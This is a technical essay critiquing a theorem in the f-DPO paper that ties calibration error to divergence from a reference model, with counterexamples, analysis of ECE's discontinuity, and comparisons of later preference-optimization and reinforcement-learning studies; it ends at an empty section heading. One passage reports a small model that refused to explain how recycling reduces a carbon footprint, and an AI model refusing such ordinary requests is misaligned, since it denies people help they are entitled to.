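Wang and colleagues support their calibration claim with an experiment and a theorem, but the theorem is false for expected calibration error (ECE). It was meant to limit how much the ECEs of two models can differ when the models give similar probabilities to the same answers. If it were true, a developer could ensure that a trained model was well calibrated by keeping it close to a well-calibrated reference model. The proof contains an error, and a two-prompt example disproves the theorem.

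### How the f-DPO paper defines ECE

Wang and colleagues let the model sample an answer $\hat Y$ to a prompt $x$. The model's confidence $\hat P$ is the probability it gave to that answer. If $Y$ is the correct answer, then

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\big|\,\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) - p\,\big|\Big].$$

To compute expected calibration error (ECE), one groups the sampled answers by confidence and takes the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If the answers given with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, that group's gap is 0.1.

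The usual version of ECE, which Guo and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2017, uses only the model's most likely answer. For questions with two possible answers, it equals the sampled version, apart from ties, because a model that is overconfident in one answer is equally underconfident in the other. With three or more answers, the two versions can differ. Suppose a model always gives three options probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and they are correct 50%, 50% and 0% of the time. The usual ECE is zero because the top answer is right as often as the model predicts. The sampled version is 0.1 because it includes the errors on the other two options.

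### The theorem and its special cases

The theorem rests on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\delta(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac12\sum_y \big|\pi_1(y\mid x)-\pi_2(y\mid x)\big|.$$

Total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. It is 0.01 between a 50/50 split and a 51/49 split.

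Theorem 2 in the f-DPO paper covers any f-divergence whose function $f$ is strictly convex. For two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$,

$$\text{ECE}(\pi_1)-\text{ECE}(\pi_2)\ \le\ 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\psi_f\big(D_f(\pi_1,\pi_2)\big)\big],$$

where $\psi_f$ is some function that goes to zero as the divergence does. Wang and colleagues work it out for two divergences:

$$\text{KL: } \ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1,\pi_2)}\Big], \qquad \text{JS: } \ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}(\pi_1,\pi_2)}\Big].$$

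This formula uses the standard Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which is half the JS penalty in the f-DPO loss. Wang and colleagues give no explicit formula for the alpha divergences.

### The steps of the proof

The proof begins by rewriting ECE as an average over prompts:

$$E(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big|\pi^*(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big|\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is the true probability that $y$ is the correct answer to the prompt $x$. The prompt-by-prompt error $E$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, separately for each prompt.

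Next, Wang and colleagues compare the errors of two models on the same prompt. Each term in the sum is a probability times a gap, and it changes by at most twice as much as the probability does. Adding up the terms shows that the two models' errors on the same prompt differ by at most $4\delta$ on average over prompts.

Pinsker's inequality then bounds total variation in terms of KL, giving $\delta\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Multiplying this by four gives the KL bound above. For JS, the proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the distance between each model and the average of the two, which gives $\delta\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{JS}}$.

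Total variation is symmetric, so the KL bound holds for both forward and reverse KL. The proof uses the divergences only to bound total variation. Therefore, even a correct theorem of this kind would not be evidence that one divergence gives better calibration than another.

### Where the proof goes wrong

Wang and colleagues' rewriting of ECE is unsound, though the steps after it are sound apart from a slip in notation. They justify the rewriting by the tower rule, which lets one compute an overall average by averaging within groups first. The rule applies to plain averages, but ECE takes the absolute value of the average over all the prompts in a confidence group. The rewritten formula instead takes the absolute value for each prompt before averaging.

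Suppose a model answers "yes" with 60% confidence on two prompts, and "yes" is right for only one of them. The gaps are +0.4 and −0.6. Their average is −0.1, so the gap used in ECE for this group is 0.1. The rewritten formula averages the absolute gaps, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 0.5.

The same thing happens within a single prompt when two answers have the same probability, because ECE groups them and the formula keeps them separate. In both cases, opposite errors can cancel in ECE but not in the prompt-by-prompt error $E$, so ECE is never larger than $E$ and can be much smaller.

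ECE can be much smaller than the prompt-by-prompt error $E$. Suppose a model gives one answer 70% probability on each of many yes-or-no questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero. But each question has a fixed correct answer, so $E$ is the average probability the model gives to the wrong answer, which is $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.42$. $E$ would be zero only if the model gave the correct answer probability 1 on every question.

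The proof shows that a trained model's ECE is at most the reference model's prompt-by-prompt error plus $4\delta$. For the forecaster, this bound is 0.42 plus $4\delta$, even though the forecaster's own ECE is zero.

The theorem as stated holds for ECE in one case, when the reference model never gives the same probability twice. Every group then contains a single answer, so no errors cancel and ECE equals $E$. But a reference model that is often unsure of the answer then has a large ECE, however good its forecasts, so the guarantee is of little use.

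The error seems to have gone unnoticed. The abstract of the ICLR version keeps the calibration claim. Wang's dissertation, which follows the published paper, includes the theorem with the same faulty step, so the published version probably contains the error too.

### A counterexample with two prompts

In a simple example, two yes-or-no prompts are equally common, and the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 on both prompts. Its sampled answers have a confidence of 0.5 and are right half the time, so its ECE is zero.

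Training then shifts 0.01 of probability to the correct answer on each prompt, so the correct answer has probability 0.51 and the wrong one 0.49. Every answer with a confidence of 0.51 is now right, and every answer with a confidence of 0.49 is wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.49 in both groups, so the ECE is also 0.49.

The total variation distance between the two models is 0.01 on each prompt, so the theorem limits the rise in ECE to 0.04. The KL divergence is about 0.0002 and the JS divergence about 0.00005, and the bounds based on them are also 0.04. ECE actually rises by twelve times that amount.

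Changing the constant would not fix the theorem. If training moves the probabilities by only 0.001, the ECE becomes 0.499 and the bound shrinks to 0.004. As the move gets smaller, the rise in ECE approaches one half, so it cannot be bounded by any function that goes to zero with the divergence.

The exact 50/50 tie isn't essential either. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 60% on five prompts, and "yes" is correct for three of them, so its ECE is again zero. If training raises "yes" to 61% on those three and lowers it to 59% on the other two, ECE rises to 0.47, while the bound is still 0.04.

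The trained model is better in both examples. Its prompt-by-prompt error falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49 in the first example. Its ECE is high because it is extremely underconfident, favoring the right answer every time but with only 51% confidence.

### Why ECE jumps

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses essentially the same two-point example to show that ECE is discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in a model's predictions can change its ECE by a large amount. It credits earlier work with noticing the problem. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) repeats the example and lists ECE's two main faults as discontinuity and difficulty of estimation.

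That difficulty comes from grouping by exact confidence. A neural network usually gives a different probability for every input, so most groups contain a single case. Researchers therefore sort confidences into bins, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and compare average confidence with average accuracy in each bin. The binned score depends heavily on the choice of bin edges.

With five equal bins, the confidences of 0.49 and 0.51 share the middle bin. The average confidence there is 0.50 and the accuracy is 0.51, so the jump almost disappears. With ten bins, an edge at 0.5 separates them, and the full jump of 0.49 returns. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the result in this example depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. They also cite two studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two real models looked better calibrated.

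The usual ECE, by contrast, is 0.49 in this example however wide the bins are, because the trained model's most likely answer always has a confidence of 0.51 and is always right.

Several newer measures avoid the jump. Błasiok and colleagues define the *distance from calibration* as the average change in predictions needed to reach the nearest perfectly calibrated model. In the example, the perfectly calibrated model nearest to the trained model is the 50/50 model, 0.01 away. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) defines the *smooth calibration error* by multiplying each prediction's error by a weight that depends on the prediction, then choosing the weights that make the average largest. The weights for two predictions cannot differ by more than the predictions do. Without that limit the measure is ECE, because the weight can then flip from +1 at 0.49 to −1 at 0.51.

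| Measure | Reference (50/50) | After a move of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, exact | 0 | 0.49 |
| ECE, ten bins | 0 | 0.49 |
| ECE, five bins | 0 | 0.01 |
| Prompt-by-prompt error | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Smooth calibration error | 0 | 0.005 |
| Distance from calibration | 0 | 0.01 |

These measures also recover part of the result Wang and colleagues wanted to prove. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the reference model is a distance $d$ from some calibrated model, and the trained model is an average total variation of $\delta$ from the reference. Then the trained model is at most $d+\delta$ from that same calibrated model. So a model that stays near a well-calibrated reference stays nearly calibrated, in the sense of Błasiok and colleagues. This bound is four times tighter than the one in the f-DPO paper, but it bounds a different quantity.

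It is less clear how often ECE jumps in practice. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) designed a continuous version of ECE that smooths a model's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. In initial experiments on pretrained image classifiers, the binned ECE stayed close to the smoothed one, and they suggest that the theoretical problems may be avoidable in practice. A language model is unlikely to produce thousands of exact 50/50 splits, and when confidences are spread widely, a small shift moves only a few of them across the edge of a bin. A violation as extreme as the one in the example is therefore unlikely, but the bound is still not guaranteed to hold.

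### The range in which the bound is informative

ECE cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. The KL version reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 0.125 nats on every prompt, and the JS version when the JS divergence is 0.031, or 0.0625 on the doubled scale of the f-DPO loss. Each of these divergences allows a total variation of at most 0.25. Moving a single yes-or-no choice from 50/50 to 75/25 is enough to bring either bound to 1. To guarantee that ECE rises by no more than 0.1, the KL divergence would have to stay below 0.00125.

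Preference training usually moves a model much further than this. The KL divergence between two models' whole responses is the sum of the divergences at each token, so a 100-token response reaches 0.125 nats if the divergence averages 0.00125 nats per token. In Wang's dissertation, the plots comparing f-DPO with PPO on film reviews have axes that run to about 20 for reverse KL and 10 for forward KL. The bound would be 12.6 at a KL of 20 and 8.9 at a KL of 10. Some of the plotted models may lie near zero, but the informative range covers less than 1% of the reverse KL axis.

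The plots don't allow this check for the other divergences. The JS axis also runs to 20, although JS cannot exceed 1.39 even on the doubled scale. The alpha axes run to 12, although the alpha divergence with α = 0.5 cannot exceed 4. The plotted values must therefore be something other than the divergence between whole responses, possibly sums over tokens.

Two refinements could widen the range, though not by enough. First, the bound takes the square root for each prompt before averaging, so it can stay below 1 when training changes the responses to only a few prompts. If a model diverged by 20 nats on 1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, its average KL would be 0.2 and the bound only 0.13. However, preference training seldom leaves responses to 99% of prompts unchanged. Second, the factor of 4 is larger than necessary for yes-or-no questions with fixed answers, where the per-prompt error changes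 by at most $\delta$. Even with a factor of 1, Pinsker's inequality would give an uninformative bound once the KL divergence reached 2 nats.

The theorem also does not match the experiment that Wang and colleagues ran to test it. The divergence in training compares probabilities of whole responses, but the experiment measures calibration on a choice between two responses, a chosen and a rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of $10^{-40}$, which is ordinary for a 100-token text. If training triples the first and cuts the second to a third, the two-way choice moves from 50/50 to 90/10. This change adds only about $10^{-40}$ to the total variation between the models, so even a correct bound on whole responses would place no practical limit on the calibration error in the experiment.

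## Measured calibration error after preference optimization

Since the theorem fails, the only evidence that divergence constraints influence calibration is one experiment. Wang and colleagues repeated the f-DPO training of the diversity experiment with each of the six divergences at $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. They measured ECE while training these eighteen models and plotted it with exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent measurements more weight.

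They conclude from the plots that ECE rises as training goes on and that a larger $\beta$ limits the rise. They don't rank the divergences. They add that OpenAI found similar trends, but OpenAI's before-and-after comparison didn't vary the penalty or the length of training.

### The size of the effect

Each divergence has its own panel and vertical scale in the plots. The axis labels are evenly spaced, so the curves for all three $\beta$ values must stay within one step of the outermost labels throughout the plotted period.

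| Divergence | ECE labels on the axis | Widest possible range of ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.32 to 0.40 |
| JS | 0.34 to 0.38 | 0.32 to 0.40 |
| Alpha 0.3 | 0.335 to 0.350 | 0.330 to 0.355 |
| Alpha 0.5 | 0.335 to 0.345 | 0.330 to 0.350 |
| Alpha 0.7 | 0.336 to 0.342 | 0.334 to 0.344 |
| Forward KL | 0.334 to 0.338 | 0.332 to 0.340 |

The ECE axis labels span 0.04 for reverse KL and 0.004 for forward KL, so two curves that look equally steep can differ tenfold in how much ECE rises. If the axes fit the data closely, ECE peaks near 0.38 or above under reverse KL and JS, around 0.35 under the alpha divergences at 0.3 and 0.5, and below 0.34 under forward KL. JS behaves like reverse KL here, as it did on diversity.

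Most of the error was probably there before preference training. All eighteen models start from the same reference model, and the six possible ranges overlap only between 0.334 and 0.340. If the curves start close to a common value, the reference model's ECE was about 0.34, and preference training added at most 0.07 under reverse KL or JS and less than 0.01 under forward KL.

That starting value weakens the practical argument for the theorem, because the argument depends on a well-calibrated reference. The reference seems badly calibrated on this task, and staying close to it preserves a calibration error of about 0.34.

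The exact values deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of test pairs or confidence bins. If they again used 256 pairs, the standard error of accuracy would be about 0.03, several times the vertical range of the forward KL panel. Comparisons between models on the same pairs are more reliable than that standard error suggests. Smoothing also makes a rising curve lag behind the measurements, so the final values may be too low.

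In the abstract of his dissertation, Wang goes further than the original paper and says that f-DPO "achieves lower expected calibration error". The preceding sentence compares f-DPO with PPO, so readers will assume this one does too, but the calibration experiment includes only f-DPO models. The claim seems to combine the finding that f-DPO diverged less than PPO at a given reward on film reviews with the theorem that ties calibration to divergence. The film-review result bears on ECE only through that theorem. If Wang means that some divergences give lower ECE than reverse KL, the plots support him for forward KL and the alpha divergences, but not for JS, the divergence he recommends trying first.

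### What the models were confident about

To measure calibration, Wang and colleagues treat each preference pair as a question with two options, the chosen and the rejected response, and count the model as right when it favors the chosen one. A model that is 70% confident in its picks is well calibrated if human raters agree with 70% of them. Raters may prefer a fluent false answer to a clumsy true one, so a model could have no calibration error on this test and still be badly miscalibrated on facts.

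It is also unclear how Wang and colleagues computed the confidence. They say only that they used "the exponentials of normalized scores" for the two responses, which can be read in at least three ways.

- **The implied rewards from the f-DPO loss.** The reference model has a probability ratio of 1 on every response, so its confidence would be exactly 50% on every pair and its ECE would be zero. That doesn't fit curves that all seem to start near 0.34.
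- **The probabilities of the whole responses, rescaled to sum to one.** If the log-probabilities of two responses differ by 10, the model's confidence is 99.995%. Almost every pair would get a confidence near 100%, and ECE would be roughly the share of pairs the model gets wrong. An ECE of 0.34 would then mean about 66% accuracy. This score also favors short responses, because each extra word makes a text less probable.
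- **The average probability per token.** Here the score would be a typical token probability, such as 0.2. A model that ranked 54% of pairs correctly would have an ECE of about 0.34 because its confidence was too low.

The last two readings both fit the plotted values but explain the rise in ECE in opposite ways. Under one, training makes the model overconfident, while under the other, ECE could rise because DPO lowers the probability of both responses, as it often does. Readers can't tell which happened without the evaluation code or a plot of accuracy against confidence.

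### How a model can score well without learning

A low ECE doesn't show that training went well. A barely trained model that picks the preferred response 55% of the time and is 55% confident in every pick would have an ECE of zero. A model that has learned much more and picks correctly 67% of the time, but is 90% confident in every pick, would have an ECE of 0.23.

The Brier score helps separate the two problems. It is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a correct pick counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model can't get a good Brier score just by reporting low confidence when its accuracy is low.

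| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.248 |
| Well trained, overconfident | 67% | 90% | 0.23 | 0.274 |
| The same model at temperature 3.1 | 67% | 67% | 0 | 0.221 |

Before rescaling, the overconfident model has the worst Brier score. Dividing its log-odds by 3.1 lowers every confidence from 90% to 67% without changing any pick, and its Brier score is then better than the barely trained model's. A developer who chose between the first two models by ECE would have rejected the more useful one.

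In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an extreme case by training a model only to reduce a calibration penalty on four-option questions. Its ECE fell almost to zero, but its accuracy fell to 25%, the same as guessing.

The f-DPO results follow the same pattern. Forward KL had the lowest ECE and, in the diversity experiment, the lowest preference accuracy, while reverse KL and JS had the highest of both. The paper doesn't report accuracies for the calibration models, so readers can't compare their calibration at equal accuracy. Forward KL may protect calibration, or the forward KL models may have learned less, and the plots are consistent with either explanation.

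### Why reverse KL training makes models overconfident

There is also a reason to expect overconfidence from the objective itself. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what the optimal model does when raters disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers response A to response B. The Bradley–Terry model sets the reward gap to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the exact solution of the penalized objective then gives

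$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the reference model gives both responses the same probability and raters split 60 to 40, the optimized model's odds of giving the majority answer are 1.5 to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ the odds are $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, so the model gives the majority answer about 98% of the time. With an 80 to 20 split, it does so 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues say that developers usually choose $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which makes the exponent at least ten. Xiao and colleagues call this effect preference collapse.

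The optimal model is still calibrated in the sense that its implied preference, $\sigma(\beta\log u(A)-\beta\log u(B))$, is exactly 60%. It is overconfident in how often it writes each response. Whether a DPO model looks overconfident on preference pairs can therefore depend on which of these probabilities the experimenter uses.

The same calculation works for the other divergences. The table gives the optimal probability of the majority answer for a 60 to 40 split and an even reference, at the three $\beta$ values from the calibration experiment.

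| Penalty | $\beta=0.1$ | $\beta=0.3$ | $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 98.3% | 79.4% | 61.1% |
| JS | 99.4% | 90.0% | 70.3% |
| Alpha 0.5 | 93.4% | 77.2% | 60.9% |
| Forward KL | 89.2% | 75.2% | 60.7% |

All four penalties exaggerate the majority at $\beta=0.1$, and a larger $\beta$ reduces the exaggeration, in line with what Wang and colleagues observed. The ranking also roughly matches the plots, with JS and reverse KL exaggerating the most and forward KL the least. But reverse KL at $\beta=0.19$ gives the same 89% as forward KL at 0.1, so in this example forward KL does better only because it is a stronger constraint at the same $\beta$.

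In practice, reference models rarely give two responses equal probability, and training stops short of the optimum. The calculation also assumes that a 60 to 40 split should be reproduced, but a split caused by careless rating calls for a different response from a split over politics. Slocum and colleagues concede that some overweighting of the majority can be useful when raters disagree by mistake, because it works like a majority vote. They cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters on Anthropic's dialogue data, much of which researchers attribute to noise.

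### Calibration on factual questions

Xiao and colleagues argue that preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, so a model trained to favor one response heavily over another also puts too much probability on one option, whether or not it is correct. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They say developers had aligned Vicuna with RLHF, and the versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 2 and Mistral with DPO.

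To measure confidence, they asked each model to reply with a single letter and rescaled its probabilities for A, B, C and D to sum to one. The 2,000 test questions came from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exams) and OpenBookQA (school science). They computed ECE on each model's most likely answer, with ten bins.

Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the aligned model on 3,000 other questions from the same sources, using the ordinary supervised loss on the correct letter. They reason that learning more about the subject reduces confidence in wrong answers much more than it raises confidence in right ones. They compared CFT with temperature scaling, which fits one temperature on held-out questions and doesn't change the model's answers.

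| Model | ECE after DPO or RLHF | With temperature scaling | With CFT | Accuracy before and after CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu, 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Vicuna, 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| Olmo 2, 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3%, 65.1% |

CFT cut ECE by 65% to 88% and raised accuracy slightly, so this comparison passes the test that the f-DPO plots fail. The models' alignment stayed about as good as before. On UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs, each model's share of correctly judged pairs rose by 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points. How well a model ranks preferences and how well it is calibrated on facts can evidently change separately, which is a reason not to infer one from the other.

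Temperature scaling removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error without any training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training sources, it matched CFT on Llama (0.068 against 0.069) and beat it on Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033), though CFT was far better on the other two models. Xiao and colleagues also report classwise ECE, which measures calibration error for every answer option instead of only the top one. On questions from the training sources, temperature scaling had lower classwise ECE than CFT on all four models.

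A second version of the method trains on the questions as well as the answers and adds a calibration penalty. It raised accuracy to between 60% and 85%, with ECE between 0.047 and 0.099. Xiao and colleagues take this as a sign that calibration and accuracy conflict beyond some threshold, but they don't know where the threshold lies for a given architecture. In principle, a model that is right 85% of the time could avoid the conflict for its top answer by reporting 85% confidence.

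These results don't show how common the problem is. Xiao and colleagues chose the four models partly because their calibration was notably poor, and they left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B because its calibration was decent in their tests. That model had also been through post-training, so post-training doesn't always cause overconfidence. The results also don't isolate the effect of reverse KL, because the models differ in their data and training recipes as well as in their alignment method. They do show that a developer can correct much of the miscalibration afterwards, with one fitted number or a short round of extra training, without repeating preference optimization under a new divergence.

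### Separating entropy from the reference penalty

Slocum and colleagues change the objective instead. The usual penalty gives both parts of reverse KL, entropy and likelihood under the reference model, the same coefficient $\beta$. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives the entropy its own coefficient, written here as $\eta$ to avoid confusion with the alpha divergences:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \eta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)].$$

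Setting $\eta=\beta$ recovers the RLHF objective. A supervised version differs from the DPO loss only in multiplying the trained model's log-probabilities by $\eta$ and the reference model's by $\beta$. The optimal model is the DPO optimum with every response's probability raised to the power $\beta/\eta$ and then normalized. The ratio $\eta/\beta$ therefore acts as a temperature on whole responses, and Slocum and colleagues call it the global temperature.

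In the 60 to 40 example with $\beta=0.1$, a global temperature of 2 lowers the majority answer's probability from 98% to 88%, and $\eta=1$ lowers it to 60%, matching the raters' split. With a uniform reference model, SPL at $\eta=0.2$ has the same optimum as DPO at $\beta=0.2$. The two differ only when the reference isn't uniform, because SPL flattens the reference distribution and a larger $\beta$ doesn't.

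Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO and with SPL, both at $\beta=0.1$. To test diversity, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured the distance between embeddings, along with GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how much the answers disagreed and how much their content varied. They paired each of these with three measures of quality: the win rate on Arena-Hard, the score from a separate reward model, and closeness to the reference model. SPL gave a better tradeoff between diversity and quality than DPO sampled at raised temperatures on all nine pairings. It did better than DPO with other sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens on six of the nine.

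When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept reusing the same name. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 varied the names but introduced fragments of words and code. SPL at a global temperature of 2 gave varied stories with fewer such errors. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable at every step, and one bad token can spoil the rest of a text. The optimal SPL model still gives the best complete response the highest probability.

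More variety also helped on hard problems when the model had many attempts. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback and gave it 128 attempts at each math problem. The table gives Pass@128 on the hardest groups from GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Method | GSM8K, hard | MATH, hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.8% | 28.0% |
| DPO, sampling temperature 1.1 | 54.1% | 30.6% |
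| DPO, sampling temperature 1.2 | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.1 | 58.3% | 29.2% |
| SPL, global temperature 1.2 | 43.1% | 31.9% |

With a single attempt, plain DPO was the best or tied for best of these models, and on medium problems it still led at 128 attempts. The gains on hard problems are modest and come from a random sample of 200 problems per dataset, only some of which were hard. When Slocum and colleagues also removed very unlikely tokens during sampling, DPO did best on GSM8K and SPL did best on MATH.

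Slocum and colleagues tested the calibration of the UltraFeedback models on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Like Xiao and colleagues, they compared the probabilities of the four answer letters with the correct answers. The DPO model was worse calibrated than the reference model, which had only supervised fine-tuning. As the global temperature increased, the ECE of the SPL models fell and was soon lower than the reference model's. Accuracy stayed about the same, and just above a global temperature of 1 it was slightly higher than DPO's.

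This is the best evidence in these studies that the form of the penalty affects factual calibration, because the starting model, the data and $\beta$ are the same throughout and accuracy barely changes. A larger $\beta$ in plain DPO might have had much the same effect, but Slocum and colleagues didn't test one. They ran f-DPO as a diversity baseline, with seven alpha values from reverse KL to forward KL, but tested calibration only for the reference model, DPO and SPL.

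## Evidence from other algorithms, larger models and other data

Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Go and colleagues tested f-DPG on models of up to 1.5 billion. Later studies compared divergences on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Han and colleagues used f-PO, a preference optimization method. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *DyJR* (2026) used checkable rewards, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used checkable rewards for mathematics and preference data for safety training.

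| Study | Feedback | Models | Training data | Divergences | Diversity measured | ECE measured | Equal-reward comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Preferences | Pythia 2.8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | Anthropic dialogues, Reddit summaries, UltraFeedback | Six | No | No | No |
| Haldar and colleagues | Checkable rewards (mathematics); preferences and a reward model (safety) | Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | Three mathematics sets; pairs of compliant answers and refusals | Six | Not in the main results | Not in the main results | No |
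| Li and colleagues | Checkable rewards | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Math 7B, OmniSQL 32B | Bird (database queries), DAPO-17K (mathematics) | Reverse KL, forward KL, JS, alpha | Pass@k, solution styles | No | On Bird only, by chance |
| *DyJR* | Checkable rewards | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics, Bird, CodeContests | JS, forward KL, reverse KL | Pass@k, strategies per problem | Not in the main results | No |

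### Win rates in preference optimization

In f-PO, the choice of divergence determines how much each training pair counts. If the human label is exact and $\Delta$ is DPO's reward gap, the loss for an alpha divergence works out to

$$\frac{1-\sigma(\Delta)^{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

This becomes the DPO loss as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

Han and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. The alpha divergence at 0.1 did best of the settings they tried. On the dialogues, GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the supervised model's 80.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for DPO and 73.0% for EXO. EXO is an earlier method equivalent to f-PO with what Han and colleagues call forward KL. They copied the DPO and EXO figures from the EXO paper. GPT-4 judged one answer to each of 100 prompts, so the lead over EXO is little more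 than one standard error and the lead over DPO more than three.

The gain over DPO probably comes from how the loss weights the pairs. When the model gives the human's choice only a 10% chance, the loss at $\alpha=0.1$, with the small label smoothing that Han and colleagues used, gives that pair half the weight of an undecided pair. DPO gives it 1.8 times the weight. If many of the pairs that the model strongly disagrees with are mislabeled, downweighting them should help it learn from noisy data, which is separate from making its outputs more varied.

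On the larger models, Han and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.99 in three of four settings and to 0.925 in the fourth. At 0.99, the loss is within about 1% of DPO's logarithmic loss for any implied preference between 10% and 99%. They also replaced the probability ratio with the score from SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the length of a response and leaves out the reference model. f-PO with $\alpha$ at 0.99 is therefore almost the same as SimPO with different settings.

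It beat SimPO by 0.6 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, and by 4.8 points (28.2% against 23.4%) on Arena-Hard with one Llama 3 model. Tuning explains these gains better than the divergence does, because the two losses are so similar. None of these larger runs constrains the distance from a reference model through the loss, so they aren't evidence about the effects of divergence constraints.

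Haldar and colleagues maximize a divergence rather than constrain it, using a loss that estimates the divergence between good and bad answers. To improve safety, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on pairs of compliant answers and refusals, and scored each model by the average of its robustness to harmful prompts and its general ability. Scores ranged from 51.2 with KL to 66.1 with Pearson chi-squared, compared with 42.7 for DPO. General ability ranged only from 47.1 to 48.8 across the six divergences, so almost all of the spread in average scores comes from robustness.

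They also trained models by reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. In one example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint, but adding preference pairs to the training restored a helpful answer. A model that refuses everything has lost nearly all its variety, but these tests show this only as lower ability.

### Rewards that a program can check

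For mathematics, programming and database queries, a program can check whether an answer is right, so training needs neither human comparisons nor a reward model. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. GRPO can include a reverse KL penalty, but DAPO, a later variant, omits it.

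Diversity is more concrete here, because a varied model should solve more problems when it gets several attempts. Li and colleagues start from the finding that training with checkable rewards often raises single-attempt accuracy while Pass@k stagnates or falls below the starting model's.

Haldar and colleagues' version of GRPO again pushes good and bad answers apart. At its theoretical optimum, the model gives only answers with above-average reward, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. With a right-or-wrong reward, every correct method would keep its share among the correct answers. The main results don't test this prediction, because they cover only single-attempt accuracy. A 1.5B model trained on one mathematics set averaged 37.4% over five tests with GRPO and between 37.5% and 38.6% with the six divergences. JS ranked first or tied for first in four of the six combinations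 of model and training set, but the differences are too small to rank the divergences reliably.

Li and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, keeps the divergence penalty but applies it only to easy problems. Before training, the reference model tries each problem eight times, and a problem counts as easy if the model solves it at least six times for Llama or seven for Qwen. The model then trains only on reward for hard problems and only on the penalty for easy ones. Li and colleagues compute the penalty from one stored correct answer per easy problem.

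With forward KL, this penalty is the ordinary supervised loss on the stored answer, and Li and colleagues describe it as a form of replaying past successes. Only correct answers are stored, so if the reference model solves a problem six times out of eight, filtering removes about a quarter of its distribution. The target is therefore better than the unfiltered reference model that forward KL in f-DPO would preserve.

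The reverse KL baseline is standard GRPO with a penalty computed on the model's own new answers, and it trains for reward on both easy and hard problems. One formula in an appendix applies the penalty only to the hard problems, but the baseline doesn't replay stored answers to easy problems in either version. The baseline therefore differs from forward KL in DPH-RL in the divergence, the problems trained for reward, the problems the penalty applies to and the answers used to compute the penalty.

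### Equal accuracy on database queries

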